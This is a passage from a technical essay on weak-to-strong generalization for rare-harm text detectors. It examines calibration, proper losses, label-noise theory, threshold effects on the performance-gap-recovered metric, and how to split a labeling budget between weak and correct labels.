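A companion result bounds the difference between the student's error and the supervisor's by C√D, where error is measured by divergence from the true probabilities. Here C = (√2/γ) × ln(1/γ), and γ is the smallest probability the models may output. If γ is 1%, C is about 650, so a D of 0.01 gives a bound of 65, although neither error can exceed 4.6. A detector of rare harm has to assign probabilities well below 1% to most texts, which makes the bound even looser.

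The experiments are more informative. Yao and colleagues used a dataset of paired responses in which one response is less harmful, and trained models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families to pick it. They used 4,000 pairs for training on correct labels, another 4,000 for the weak labels and 4,000 for testing. The smallest models, trained on correct labels, were already accurate and fairly well calibrated:

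| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.45% | 0.049 |
| GPT-2-Base | 90.95% | 0.042 |

Better supervisors produced more accurate students. Larger students tended to have a higher ECE, and as the supervisor got larger, the student's ECE first fell and then rose. When the team trained students for more passes through the weak labels, accuracy and ECE both fell toward the supervisor's. GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, even became less accurate than the GPT-2-Base model supervising it.

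Inheriting the supervisor's calibration helped in these experiments because the supervisors were well calibrated, but in the process the students lost the accuracy they had gained. With a badly calibrated supervisor, longer training would presumably worsen both calibration and accuracy. The models are small and old, and pairs have no rare class, so the study can't show what happens to calibration when 1% of texts are harmful.

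### Gain and disagreement

Proper losses are also useful in weak-to-strong research because, under some assumptions, the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. Researchers can measure this disagreement without correct labels.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove this for squared error. The student keeps its internal representation fixed and fits a final layer to the weak labels. The theorem says

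student error ≤ weak error − misfit

where misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15.

The proof is geometric. Training picks the function closest to the supervisor's predictions from the set of functions the student can produce. The theorem assumes that this set is convex, meaning that the average of any two functions in it is also in it, and that it contains the truth, which is called realizability. Under these conditions, the lines from the student to the supervisor and from the student to the truth meet at a right angle or wider. Pythagoras' theorem then gives the inequality. The student can only have moved toward the truth, so all of its disagreement with the supervisor counts as improvement.

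This applies to the Brier score, because a detector's Brier score is its squared distance from the true probabilities plus a constant that is the same for every model. Log loss needs a more general theorem, which Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, provide. They prove the inequality for Bregman divergences, a family of distance-like measures that includes squared error and KL divergence. For log loss it becomes

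student log loss ≤ weak log loss − average KL(student‖weak)

The student has to minimize this same divergence, but with its own probability first, whereas standard training puts the supervisor's first. Suppose the supervisor gives a text a 1% probability of harm and the student gives it 50%. The penalty is 0.64 in standard training and 1.61 in the reversed version. If the supervisor gives 50% and the student 1%, the penalties are swapped. Compared with standard training, the reversed version therefore penalizes the student less for dropping a false alarm and more for catching harm that the supervisor missed.

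The convexity requirement is a problem for ordinary classifiers. A linear probe turns its score into a probability with an S-shaped curve. The average of two such curves can have two steps with a flat stretch between them, which no single probe can produce. Mulgund and Pabbaraju avoid this problem by training a weighted average of k probes, which adds an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Charikar and colleagues tried non-convex sets on synthetic data and found that gain still matched misfit closely.

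Real data fit the theorems less well. Mulgund and Pabbaraju used GPT-2 to supervise three larger GPT-2 models on four text datasets, with k = 100. Every student had a lower log loss than its supervisor, and larger students had both more misfit and more gain. But misfit was consistently larger than gain, whereas under the theorem gain should be at least as large as misfit. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of this to a lack of realizability, since even students trained on correct labels had a clearly nonzero loss. In one of the molecular datasets that Charikar and colleagues used, the student's actual error exceeded weak error minus misfit for all eight supervisors. In another, that difference was negative for four of the eight, which is impossible for an actual error. The difference was still useful for choosing a supervisor, and using it led to the best choice on two datasets out of three.

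*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) removes the convexity and realizability assumptions. Its inequality holds on average over the randomness in training and has an explicit correction term. Researchers can't calculate this term without correct labels, because it depends on how far the student is from the truth.

None of these theorems guarantees better accuracy or AUROC. Mulgund and Pabbaraju say directly that a link between accuracy and misfit in the loss is "not theoretically guaranteed". Accuracy changes only when a probability crosses the threshold, and AUROC only when two texts change order. Proper losses respond to every change in probability, so the scores can move in opposite directions. Take four harmful and four benign texts:

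| | Supervisor | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for harmful texts | 51% for all four | 90% for three, 40% for one |
| Probabilities for benign texts | 49% for all four | 10% for three, 60% for one |
| Brier score | 0.240 | 0.098 |
| Accuracy at a threshold of 50% | 100% | 75% |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.94 |

The student's Brier score is less than half the supervisor's, but the student makes two mistakes and the supervisor makes none. Recovery can therefore be positive on log loss or the Brier score while being negative on the metrics in the earlier sections.

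### When nearly every example is benign

Critics of this approach point out that good average calibration is weak evidence of a useful detector when harm is rare. If 1% of texts are harmful, a detector that gives every text a probability of 1% is perfectly calibrated but can't separate harmful texts from harmless ones. Even when a detector does separate them, the average can hide a serious error. Suppose a detector gives 100 of 10,000 texts a probability of 90%, but only 50 of those are harmful, and it is perfectly calibrated on the rest. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.4 percentage points, although its probabilities are 40 points too high on the texts that reviewers would read.

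This is a strong argument against reporting ECE alone, but a weaker one against proper losses. The constant detector has no calibration error, but it separates harmful texts from harmless ones no better than random scores do, so its corrected log loss is worse than the weak supervisor's. Harmful texts also count for more in log loss than their number suggests. In the running example, they are 1% of the data but contribute about three quarters of the ceiling's corrected log loss. Researchers can also report calibration separately for texts that get high probabilities, where an error of 40 points would be obvious.

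The drawback is that the result is less precise. If three quarters of the loss comes from 100 harmful texts, a few confident misses can change the result, especially with log loss. The Brier score limits how much any one text can contribute, but for the same reason it barely distinguishes a probability of 1% from one of 0.01%, which matters a great deal when harm is that rare.

### Calibrating without trusted labels

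A harder objection is that checking calibration seems to require correct labels, and weak-to-strong experiments simulate a setting without them. Researchers have the labels and can use them to score the three models, but a team supervising a system beyond its understanding wouldn't have them to recalibrate the student.

Kong and colleagues show that some recalibration is possible without labels if a weaker model is known to be calibrated. For example, suppose a strong model gives half of the cases 10% and the other half 70%, an average of 40%. If a calibrated weak model gives every case 50%, the true positive rate across all cases is 50%, so the strong model must be miscalibrated. Their method makes the smallest change that removes the contradiction. For the Brier score, this means adding 10 points to each probability, which gives 20% and 80%. The strong model's Brier score then improves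 by 0.01 whatever the true labels are, as long as the weak model is calibrated. For log loss, the smallest change would add a constant to every log odds, as the base-rate correction does.

In tests on three families of language models with 8 billion parameters, Kong and colleagues used the original pretrained version of each model to recalibrate the version trained to follow instructions. They report that ECE fell by more than 40% on common benchmarks. For harm detection, a good outside estimate of prevalence could replace the weak model as the reference for recalibrating the student. If a student's probabilities average 40% on a pool where about 1% of texts are harmful, it is clearly miscalibrated, and we can tell without labeling any texts. But this only corrects the average, so the student could still be overconfident about one kind of text.

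Weak labels may help with such groups. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) studies multicalibration, which requires calibration within many overlapping groups as well as overall. Errors estimated from weak data agreed well with those estimated from correct labels, and corrections based on weak data improved the predictions. But this approach would probably not help with a kind of harm that the supervisor always misses, because the supervisor's labels would contain no evidence of the error.

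Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that disagreement on unlabeled data can't always show whether a student has improved on its supervisor. They construct two situations with the same texts, supervisors and students, which differ only in the unknown truth. The misfit, which measures the disagreement between student and supervisor, is 1 in both, but the student's squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's in one situation and 3 lower in the other. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Charikar and colleagues, because the truth here lies outside what the student can represent.

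The most practical reply, from the same paper, is that a limited number of correct labels can supply the little that unlabeled data leave out. The number needed depends on how many questions the unlabeled data leave open, not on the size of the student's representation. The proofs cover squared error and students whose predictions depend linearly on their labels, so they don't directly apply to full fine-tuning. Labeling random texts would also be inefficient when harm is rare, so a team could instead label more of the texts to which the student gives high probabilities, then weight the labels to match the pool.

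## What weak labels do to a rare class

A student may recover little of the gap because it ranks texts poorly, or because it ranks them well but uses the wrong threshold. A team with a few correct labels can fix the threshold after training, but not the ranking.

Theory on noisy labels gives some support to the more hopeful explanation, that weak supervision mainly shifts the threshold. However, the clearest results assume that a supervisor is equally likely to miss every harmful text, which is probably not true of real supervisors.

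### One supervisor, three sets of hard labels

Suppose the weak supervisor from the running example, whose scores average 0 for benign texts and 1 for harmful ones, labels a pool of 100,000 texts, of which 1,000 are harmful. If its probabilities are calibrated to this 1% prevalence, a text needs a score of 5.10 to get a probability of 0.5, and almost certainly no text in the pool scores that high. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the hard labels are then all "benign", and a student trained on them can learn only to give that answer every time.

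If the supervisor learned from balanced data instead, a probability of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0.5. The supervisor then flags about 691 harmful texts and 30,545 benign ones. A team that knows the prevalence could also set the threshold so that the supervisor flags exactly 1% of the pool.

| Threshold | Harmful flagged | Benign flagged | Weak prevalence | Weak positives that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
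| 0.5, calibrated to 1% | 0 | 0 | 0% | none |
| Set to flag 1% of texts | 87 | 913 | 1% | 8.7% |
| 0.5, trained on balanced data | 691 | 30,545 | 31% | 2.2% |

The supervisor ranks the texts identically in all three rows, with an AUROC of 0.760. Matching the share of texts labeled harmful to the true prevalence makes the weak positives most accurate, but more than nine in ten are still wrong, and the supervisor now misses 91% of the harmful texts.

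Keeping only the most confident labels is of limited help. Burns and colleagues tried this, taking the top 5% to 20% of examples from each class. For the supervisor trained on balanced data, the top 5% of weak positives would be about 1,560 texts, of which about 119 (7.6%) would be harmful.

Soft labels avoid the problem in principle because they preserve the supervisor's ranking of the texts. When calibrated to 1% prevalence, the supervisor gives a typical benign text a 0.6% probability of harm and a typical harmful one 1.6%. When trained on balanced data, it gives them 38% and 62%. Correcting the log-odds for the new base rate turns one set of labels into the other, so a student that reproduced either set exactly would rank the texts the same way.

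In practice, a student may learn less from the calibrated labels than from the labels produced by balanced training. A student that reproduces the calibrated labels exactly has an average training loss only 0.005 lower than one that gives every text the same probability. For the labels from balanced training, the difference is 0.09. Because the difference is so small for the calibrated labels, a student trained on them only briefly could still give nearly the same probability to every text.

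Some supervisors, such as human reviewers, may give only yes/no answers, but a team could average several answers for each text into a soft label. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) estimates the best balanced error and AUROC that any detector could reach on a task, and it covers labels averaged this way. With k answers for each of n texts, the estimation error is of order 1/√k + 1/n^(1/3).

Measuring rare harm takes many answers. A team would need about 400 to measure a probability of 1% with a standard error of half a percentage point. The paper's bound on the estimate of balanced error is also 50 times looser at 1% prevalence than on balanced data.

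### Errors that depend only on the true class

The simplest theory assumes that the supervisor misses every harmful text with the same probability m and flags every benign text with the same probability f. This is class-conditional label noise. If p is the true probability that a text is harmful, the probability that its weak label is positive is

noisy probability = (1 − m) × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (1 − m − f) × p

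As long as m + f is below 1, the noisy probability increases linearly with p. A student that fits the weak labels perfectly would output the noisy probability, so it would rank texts in the same order as a student that fits correct labels perfectly.

Suppose the supervisor misses 20% of harmful texts and flags 5% of benign ones. The noisy probability is then 0.05 + 0.75 × p.

| True probability of harm | Probability learned from weak labels |
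|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 1% | 5.75% |
| 4.8% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 42.5% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 100% | 80% |

With the default threshold of 0.5, the student flags only texts whose true probability of harm is above 60%. A team that considers a miss as bad as 20 false alarms would want to flag every text with a probability of harm above 4.8%. If it applied that threshold to the student's output, it would flag every text, because the output never falls below 5%. To fix this, the team would have to subtract 0.05 from the output and divide the result by 0.75, which requires knowing both error rates. The log-odds correction would not fix it.

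Menon, Van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, showed that one can optimize balanced error (1 minus balanced accuracy) and AUROC without knowing the labels' error rates. They call these two metrics "corruption-immune". They used a more general framework, which they credit to a 2013 paper by Scott and others, in which the "positive" and "negative" training sets are each a mixture of the two true classes. Other metrics need the error rates, but the paper shows how to estimate these from the weak labels alone.

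In the example, balanced accuracy on the weak labels is highest when the threshold equals the weak prevalence, which is 5.75% if 1% of texts are harmful. An output of 5.75% corresponds to a true probability of 1%, which is the best threshold for balanced accuracy on correct labels. A team could therefore find the best threshold without any correct labels.

Plain accuracy is less robust to label errors. If the weak labels have the same error rate for both classes, a true probability of 50% stays at 50% and the default threshold remains correct. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) points out that this robustness disappears when the rates differ between classes. According to *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021), earlier work showed how to minimize ordinary classification error even then, given the class proportions in both noisy training sets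 and in the test data. A team without correct labels is unlikely to know these proportions.

This theory is the best argument for scoring weak-to-strong experiments by ranking or balanced accuracy. But it assumes the student has unlimited data. With limited data, noise makes the correct ranking much harder to learn. Suppose one kind of text is harmful 0.1% of the time and another 1% of the time. In the weak labels, these rates become 5.08% and 5.75%. For the difference to be twice its standard error, a team would need about 540 correct labels or about 9,000 weak labels for each kind of text.

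### Measuring a student against weak labels

Even when the noise leaves the ideal ranking intact, it changes the AUROC that researchers measure if they have only weak labels. Write a for the share of weak positives that are truly harmful, and b for the share of weak negatives that are. Now draw one weak positive and one weak negative at random:

- With probability a(1 − b), the weak positive is harmful and the weak negative is benign. The student ranks the pair correctly with a probability equal to its true AUROC.
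- With probability (1 − a)b, the labels are the wrong way round, so a correct ranking counts as a mistake.
- Otherwise both texts belong to the same true class, and the student is right half the time.

Adding these up gives

AUROC on weak labels = 0.5 + (a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

*Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) uses the same relation for training losses. With 20% of harmful texts missed and 5% of benign ones flagged, prevalence makes a large difference:

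| | Balanced data | 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| a, weak positives that are harmful | 94.1% | 13.9% |
| b, weak negatives that are harmful | 17.4% | 0.2% |
| A true AUROC of 0.90 measures as | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| A perfect detector measures as | 0.88 | 0.57 |

At 1% prevalence, a very good student looks barely better than guessing. Raising its true AUROC from 0.90 to 0.95 would raise its measured AUROC by 0.038 on balanced data but by only 0.007 at 1% prevalence.

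A team can compensate for weak labels by collecting many more of them. With 1,000 correct labels, about 10 of them for harmful texts, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.05. The team would need about 40,000 weak labels to match that precision, even if it knew a and b exactly. Accuracy against weak labels is hardly more informative. At 1% prevalence, a perfect detector would agree with 94.85% of the weak labels, and one that never flags anything would agree with 94.25%.

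These figures matter because researchers use weak labels to decide when to stop training. Burns and colleagues used their students' accuracy against weak labels on language tasks, while EleutherAI used AUROC against weak labels.

Burns and colleagues also measured the gain from using correct labels to decide when to stop training, which they call cheating. On the language tasks, this gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training, and 10 points higher than stopping based on weak labels. Stopping based on weak labels therefore captured only about a third of the available gain. For reward models, where the team did not otherwise stop early, cheating added about 5 points. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the stopping point that scores best on noisy test results is partly the result of luck.

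The likely cause is that students gradually learn their supervisors' mistakes. In the reward-model experiments, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then began to fall well before the first pass through the training data ended. The auxiliary term that rewards confident predictions reduced this effect on the language tasks. When the gap between the two models was large, using true labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training gained 15 points without the term and about 5 with it.

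The term may well help less with rare harm. The team reports negative results with related confidence losses on highly imbalanced training data. When classes aren't balanced, the team recommends replacing the term's fixed 50% share of positives with a share computed from the weak model's predictions. In the pool of 100,000 texts, the share computed from the predictions of the supervisor trained on balanced data would be 31% instead of 1%.

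The language and reward-model data had no rare class, so the experiments don't show how much early stopping on weak labels would reduce performance in harm detection. They also report only accuracy, which can't separate a worse ranking from a shifted threshold. The table above suggests that the loss would be larger with a rare class. Measured against the weak labels, a student that copied its supervisor's hard labels exactly would have an AUROC of 1, while a perfect detector would have 0.88 on balanced data and only 0.57 at 1% prevalence. Early stopping on weak labels therefore favors copying if the student is able to copy them.

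### When supervisors miss particular kinds of harm

Under class-conditional noise, label errors are random within each class, so the strong model can't learn to copy them. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, object that a weak model's errors aren't random, because it gives certain texts the wrong label every time. For example, a supervisor might catch every threat in plain English but miss every threat in slang.

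The error rates don't show whether a student can learn the supervisor's errors. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 harmful texts use coded language and the supervisor misses all of them, while its 4,950 false alarms are all news reports about violence. It still misses 20% of harmful texts and flags 5% of benign ones. A student that learned which kinds of text get flagged would reproduce the labels exactly, and its true AUROC would be 0.875, the same as the supervisor's.

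If the errors had been random within each class, a student with enough data could have ranked every harmful text above every benign one. With a perfect ceiling, PGR on AUROC would be 0 for the systematic errors and 1 for the random ones, even though the error rates are the same. Moving the threshold wouldn't help with the systematic errors, since the coded threats have the same scores as ordinary benign texts.

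Burns and colleagues found a similar contrast with linear probes on SciQ. In one version, the supervisor used only some of the student's input features, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's labels perfectly, and it hardly improved on them. In another, the team flipped correct labels at random until their error rate matched the supervisor's, and the student became substantially more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

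They then fine-tuned on weak labels with other patterns of error. One set was wrong on the longest texts, another on the shortest, and another on the texts the ceiling model got right with the most confidence. Every set was exactly as accurate as the real supervisor's labels, yet recovery varied widely. In the most extreme test, they wrote the weak label into each prompt, which made it trivial to copy. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term.

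Real supervisors' errors fall somewhere between random and perfectly predictable. In the main experiments, students usually agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer than smaller ones did. This is encouraging, but the models in these experiments were not especially good at imitating each other.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, extend the theory to errors that depend on the text. The formula for the noisy probability stays the same, but m and f can now differ from text to text. In one special case, a text has the same error rate e, below 50%, whether it is harmful or benign. Then

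p > t exactly when the noisy probability > t + e × (1 − 2t)

The extra term disappears at t = 50%, so the default threshold still works and accuracy is safe. Every other threshold moves by an amount that depends on the text, so balanced accuracy is no longer safe. This is the reverse of the result for class-conditional noise.

This is a problem for rare harm, where the useful thresholds are far below 50%. A threshold of 1% on the true probability corresponds to a threshold on the noisy probability of about 2% for texts with an error rate of 1% and 20.6% for texts with an error rate of 20%, so no single threshold on the noisy probability suits both.

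Weak labels can also distort the ranking when their error rate differs between texts. A harmless text with an error rate of 20% has a 20% chance of being labeled harmful. A text with a 10% chance of being harmful and an error rate of 1% has only a 10.8% chance of being labeled harmful, so a student that fits the weak labels perfectly would rank the harmless text higher.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan prove that label errors leave the ideal ranking unchanged if they are most common where the true answer is most uncertain, become less common as it gets more certain in either direction, and meet a technical condition on the two error rates. They consider this reasonable for human annotators, who make more mistakes on harder cases.

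The coded threats break this rule, because their harm is clear to anyone who knows the code, yet the supervisor mislabels all of them. They also break the theory's more basic assumption that m + f is below 1 for every text, because m is 1 for any kind of harm the supervisor always misses.

### When a student can correct its supervisor

A student can still classify such texts correctly if it already represents them as similar to harmful texts that the supervisor does detect. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan turn this idea into conditions under which a student provably corrects its supervisor's errors. They first define which texts are neighbours, such as paraphrases of each other.

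Their theory assumes that fewer than half of the texts in each class have the wrong label. It also assumes expansion, which means that wrongly labelled texts have many correctly labelled neighbours. Any group that makes up more than a minimum share of the wrongly labelled texts must have neighbours that make up more than c times that share of the correctly labelled texts. For example, if c is 0.5, a group with 40% of the wrongly labelled texts must have more than 20% of the correctly labelled texts as neighbours.

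Finally, the student must usually give neighbours the same answer. Then copying the supervisor's error on a coded threat would also make the student wrong about plain paraphrases of that threat, and training penalizes those mistakes because the supervisor labelled the paraphrases correctly. Earlier theories required a student to treat all neighbours alike, but here it only has to do so on average. For example, if its answers for a text and a random neighbour differ 2% of the time, at most 10% of texts can have answers that differ from those of more than a fifth of their neighbours.

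Whether a student improves on its weak labels depends heavily on what kind of model it is. The paper describes a supervisor that labels reviews positive if they contain "incredible" and negative if they contain "horrible". A student that only counts words can learn only those two rules. A linear probe on a pretrained language model's representation of the text does better than the rules, and also works on reviews that contain neither word.

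Precision is a poor guide to whether a student can correct a set of weak labels. Of the three sets of hard labels for the pool of 100,000 texts, only those from the supervisor trained on balanced data meet the condition on each class. They are wrong for 31% of each class, and because harm is rare, only 2.2% of their positives are right. The other two sets fail the condition because one misses every harmful text and the other misses 91% of them.

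Meeting this condition isn't enough, however. Coded threats that resemble only each other would have no correctly labelled neighbours, so the student would have no reason to treat them as harmful. The paper shows that expansion can be checked with finite data and reports evidence for it in its own experiments, which it describes as limited in scope.

Li and Cai reach a related conclusion about choosing a supervisor. For squared error and a student that fits a linear layer on a fixed representation, they show that

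student's error = error with correct labels + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

The student filters out the part of the supervisors' error that it cannot represent. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The difference depends only on whether the student can represent the larger component of the supervisors' error. This agrees with Burns and colleagues' results when they varied the pattern of errors.

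Overall error is an even worse guide when harm is rare. The supervisor that misses the 200 coded threats makes 5,150 mistakes, nearly all of them false alarms. A supervisor that made half as many false alarms but missed every harmful text would make only 3,475 mistakes. It would look clearly better by that measure, even though every text it flagged would be benign.

### A few correct labels or many weak ones

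A team could spend some of its money on correct labels instead of looking for a better weak supervisor. Mallen and Belrose studied how to divide a budget between weak and correct labels. They priced correct labels at $1 each and weak labels at $0.10 each in an imaginary currency. The student trained first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones.

Averaged over five tasks, the best choice depended on the budget:

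| Budget | Best use |
|---|---|
| Up to $64 | Weak labels only |
| $256 to $512 | Many weak labels and some correct ones |
| $1,024 or more | Correct labels only |

With a small budget, a team can't buy enough correct labels to train on, so a larger number of weak labels is more useful. With a large budget, it can train the student almost entirely on correct labels, and weak ones add nothing. The middle range between these budgets was less pronounced when the weak labels were better, because weak labels alone then worked well.

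The pool and test set were balanced, so these amounts don't apply when harm is rare. On balanced data, $1,024 buys about 512 harmful examples with correct labels. At 1% prevalence, the same budget would buy about 10 by random sampling, which is probably far too few to train on. Weak labels would therefore probably stay useful at much larger budgets.

A team can get more from its correct labels by choosing carefully which texts to label. Mallen and Belrose tried using them on the texts the student was least certain about after training on weak labels, those it gave a probability closest to 50%. With a budget of about $257, accuracy was 79% instead of 77%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs.

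For rare harm, this method's result would depend on how the soft labels are calibrated. Suppose the student has learned the soft labels in the running example exactly. If they are calibrated to 1% prevalence, every probability in the pool is probably below 50%, so the method picks the highest-scoring texts, and about 89 of the 1,024 it picks would be harmful. If the labels come from a supervisor trained on balanced data, a text labeled 50% has a true probability of being harmful of 1%. The method would then find about 10 harmful texts, no more than random sampling would.

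Choosing texts by score has a more serious limitation if the supervisor misses a whole kind of harm. A student that has inherited the error gives those texts low scores, so the team would rarely check them. EleutherAI concludes from its uneven results that someone has to use a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision to verify whether a student has generalized as intended. A large enough random sample with correct labels would include the coded threats, but they make up only 0.2% of the pool, so the team would need about 25,000 correct labels to find 50 of them.

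## How thresholds and base-rate shifts create or hide recovery

PGR computed from accuracy or balanced accuracy combines the effects of ranking and threshold in one number. Researchers with correct test-set labels can separate the two effects.

### Ranking cost and threshold cost

Take a score that needs a threshold, such as balanced accuracy. A model falls short of a perfect score by the sum of two costs:

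ranking cost = 1 − score at the best threshold

threshold cost = score at the best threshold − score at the actual threshold

No choice of threshold can reduce the ranking cost. The threshold cost is zero if the model already uses the best threshold, and positive otherwise. With R for ranking cost and T for threshold cost, PGR becomes

PGR = (R_weak − R_student) / G + (T_weak − T_student) / G

where G is the gap between the ceiling and the weak supervisor:

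G = (R_weak − R_ceiling) + (T_weak − T_ceiling)

The first term of PGR is its ranking part and the second is its threshold part. If all three models use their best thresholds, the threshold part is zero. PGR on balanced accuracy is then 0.55 in the running example, close to the 0.59 on AUROC.

The ceiling's threshold also affects PGR, because it changes G. Suppose the supervisor and the student use their best thresholds for balanced data, while the ceiling flags texts that score above 2 instead of 1. The ceiling's balanced accuracy falls from 84.1% to 73.9%, below the student's 77.3%, and PGR rises from 0.55 to 1.74. The student now seems to beat the ceiling, although the ceiling still ranks texts better.

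Such effects could occur in real experiments. The evaluation code that Burns and colleagues released picks the class with the higher probability, so every model uses a threshold of 0.5, whether or not that suits its scores. They warn that the code's settings are not exactly those of their paper. Their plotting notebook also omits any pair in which the supervisor is at least as accurate as the ceiling. This avoids dividing by zero or a negative gap, but it could exclude a pair whose ceiling has low accuracy only because of its threshold. In the running example, a ceiling with a threshold of 2.5 would be 65.1% accurate, compared with 69.1% for the supervisor, so the notebook would drop the pair.

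Researchers should choose the best thresholds on separate examples from the ones they use for scoring. Otherwise they will pick thresholds that happen to suit the test sample, and the performance lost to ranking errors will look smaller than it is.

### Three misleading recoveries

In the first case, the student ranks texts as well as the ceiling, so d is 2 for both. The student learned from a pool in which about 12% of texts were harmful, and its probabilities are calibrated to that pool. Its default probability threshold of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a score of 2, whereas the best threshold for balanced data is a score of 1. As a result, it catches only 50% of harmful texts instead of 84%, and its PGR is 0.31 on balanced data, although its PGR on AUROC is 1. Moving the threshold would close the whole gap, but a reader who saw only the PGR on balanced data would conclude that weak supervision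 had mostly failed.

The second case is the reverse. The supervisor learned from data in which about 18% of texts were harmful, so its default threshold corresponds to a score of 2, and its balanced accuracy is 56.8%. The student copies the supervisor's ranking exactly but uses a threshold of 0.5 on the same scale, which is the best threshold for balanced data. Its balanced accuracy is 69.1%, which gives a PGR of 0.45 even though it ranks texts no better than the supervisor does.

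The third case uses the same student as the first, but the test set is 1% harmful and the score is plain accuracy. The supervisor and the ceiling keep the thresholds that suit balanced data. Among 9,900 benign texts, the student raises about 225 false alarms, the ceiling 1,571 and the supervisor 3,055. The student's high threshold is now an advantage, and its PGR is 1.87. A detector that never flagged anything would score higher, with a PGR of 1.99.

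| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Ranking part | Threshold part | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden recovery | 69.1% | 73.9% | 84.1% | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| Manufactured recovery | 56.8% | 69.1% | 84.1% | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Shifted test set | 69.1% | 97.2% | 84.1% | 0.003 | 1.87 | 1.87 |

On the shifted test set, the ranking part almost disappears because all three models would be about 99% accurate at their best thresholds. Balanced accuracy would have kept PGR at 0.31 there, but it would not have helped in the other two cases.

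Readers can make a rough check if a paper reports recall and the false positive rate for each model. If both classes have normal scores with the same spread,

d = Φ⁻¹(recall) − Φ⁻¹(false positive rate)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The student in the first case has a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 2.3%, so d is 0 − (−2) = 2. The ceiling has 84.1% and 15.9%, which also gives 2. Real scores will fit normal curves less well, but a large difference between this check and the reported PGR would be a good reason to ask for the AUROCs.

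Whether the threshold part should count as recovery depends on what the team can do after training. If it has some correct labels, it can move the threshold, and a PGR of 0.31 understates how well the student can perform. If it has none and must use the default threshold, 0.31 is accurate for the detector it would get.

### The confidence loss and its built-in prior

A training method can also move the threshold. The auxiliary confidence loss, which produced the largest gains for Burns and colleagues on language tasks, has this form:

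loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own decision)

CE is cross-entropy, or log loss. The student's decision is 1 if its probability is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The weight α rises steadily from zero over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The loss is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the weak label and the student's decision. For example, with a weak label of 0.3, a decision of 1 and an α of 0.5, the target is 0.65.

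The threshold t changes with every batch so that exactly half of the examples are above it. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this "incorporates a prior over the distribution of labels into training", and say that this balancing is practical only when there are few classes. It had little effect for most model pairs and datasets, but improved results significantly in a few settings.

This could happen, for example, in the case of manufactured recovery, where the supervisor gives a text with a score of 0.5 an 18% probability of harm. In a balanced pool, half of the texts score above 0.5, so with α at 0.5 the target is about 0.59 just above that score and 0.09 just below it. A student that had learned only the supervisor's ranking would then have the best threshold for balanced data and a PGR of 0.45.

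This is an inference from the formula, and the effect is unlikely to explain most of the gain in the original experiments, where the supervisors learned from roughly balanced data and probably already had reasonable thresholds. Burns and colleagues also found that the confidence loss made students agree less with their supervisors, mainly on examples the supervisors got wrong. That fits their explanation that the student learns to overrule mistakes, but it doesn't rule out a threshold effect, because in the manufactured case 65% of the changed decisions are corrections even though the ranking stays the same.

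At 1% prevalence, fixing the share at one half would probably do serious damage. A batch of 32 texts would contain no harmful text 72% of the time, but the loss would still treat 16 of them as harmful. Across all batches, at least 98% of the texts it treated as harmful would be benign. If the supervisor's soft labels were calibrated to 1% prevalence, the targets would be above 0.5 for half of the pool, and the student would learn to flag half of all texts.

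PGR could make the result look excellent or terrible. Suppose this student has only the supervisor's ranking, and the supervisor and the ceiling are both calibrated to 1% prevalence and use the default threshold:

| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 67.1% | 54.8% | 3.5 |
| Accuracy at 1% prevalence | 99.00% | 50.7% | 99.05% | about −990 |
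| AUROC | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.921 | 0 |

Burns and colleagues advise computing the share of positives from the weak predictions, and their released code does this by averaging the soft labels in each batch and marking that share of the batch as positive. If the supervisor had learned from balanced data, its labels would average about 40% on a pool with 1% harmful texts, so the code would mark 13 texts in a batch of 32. Calibrated labels would average 1%, but because of how the code interpolates between scores, it would still mark one text in every batch, or 3.1%. In most batches, that text would be benign. A batch of 3,200 would solve the rounding problem, because the code would mark 32 texts, or 1%.

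EleutherAI tested a version without a threshold. It uses the student's own probabilities as the second target instead of yes/no decisions, which rewards confidence without fixing how many examples are positive. EleutherAI also tried training only on examples the student was still unsure about. Neither method was convincingly better than ordinary training, but the comparisons used standard language datasets, so they provide little evidence about a rare class.

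### When the supervisor's data and the pool differ

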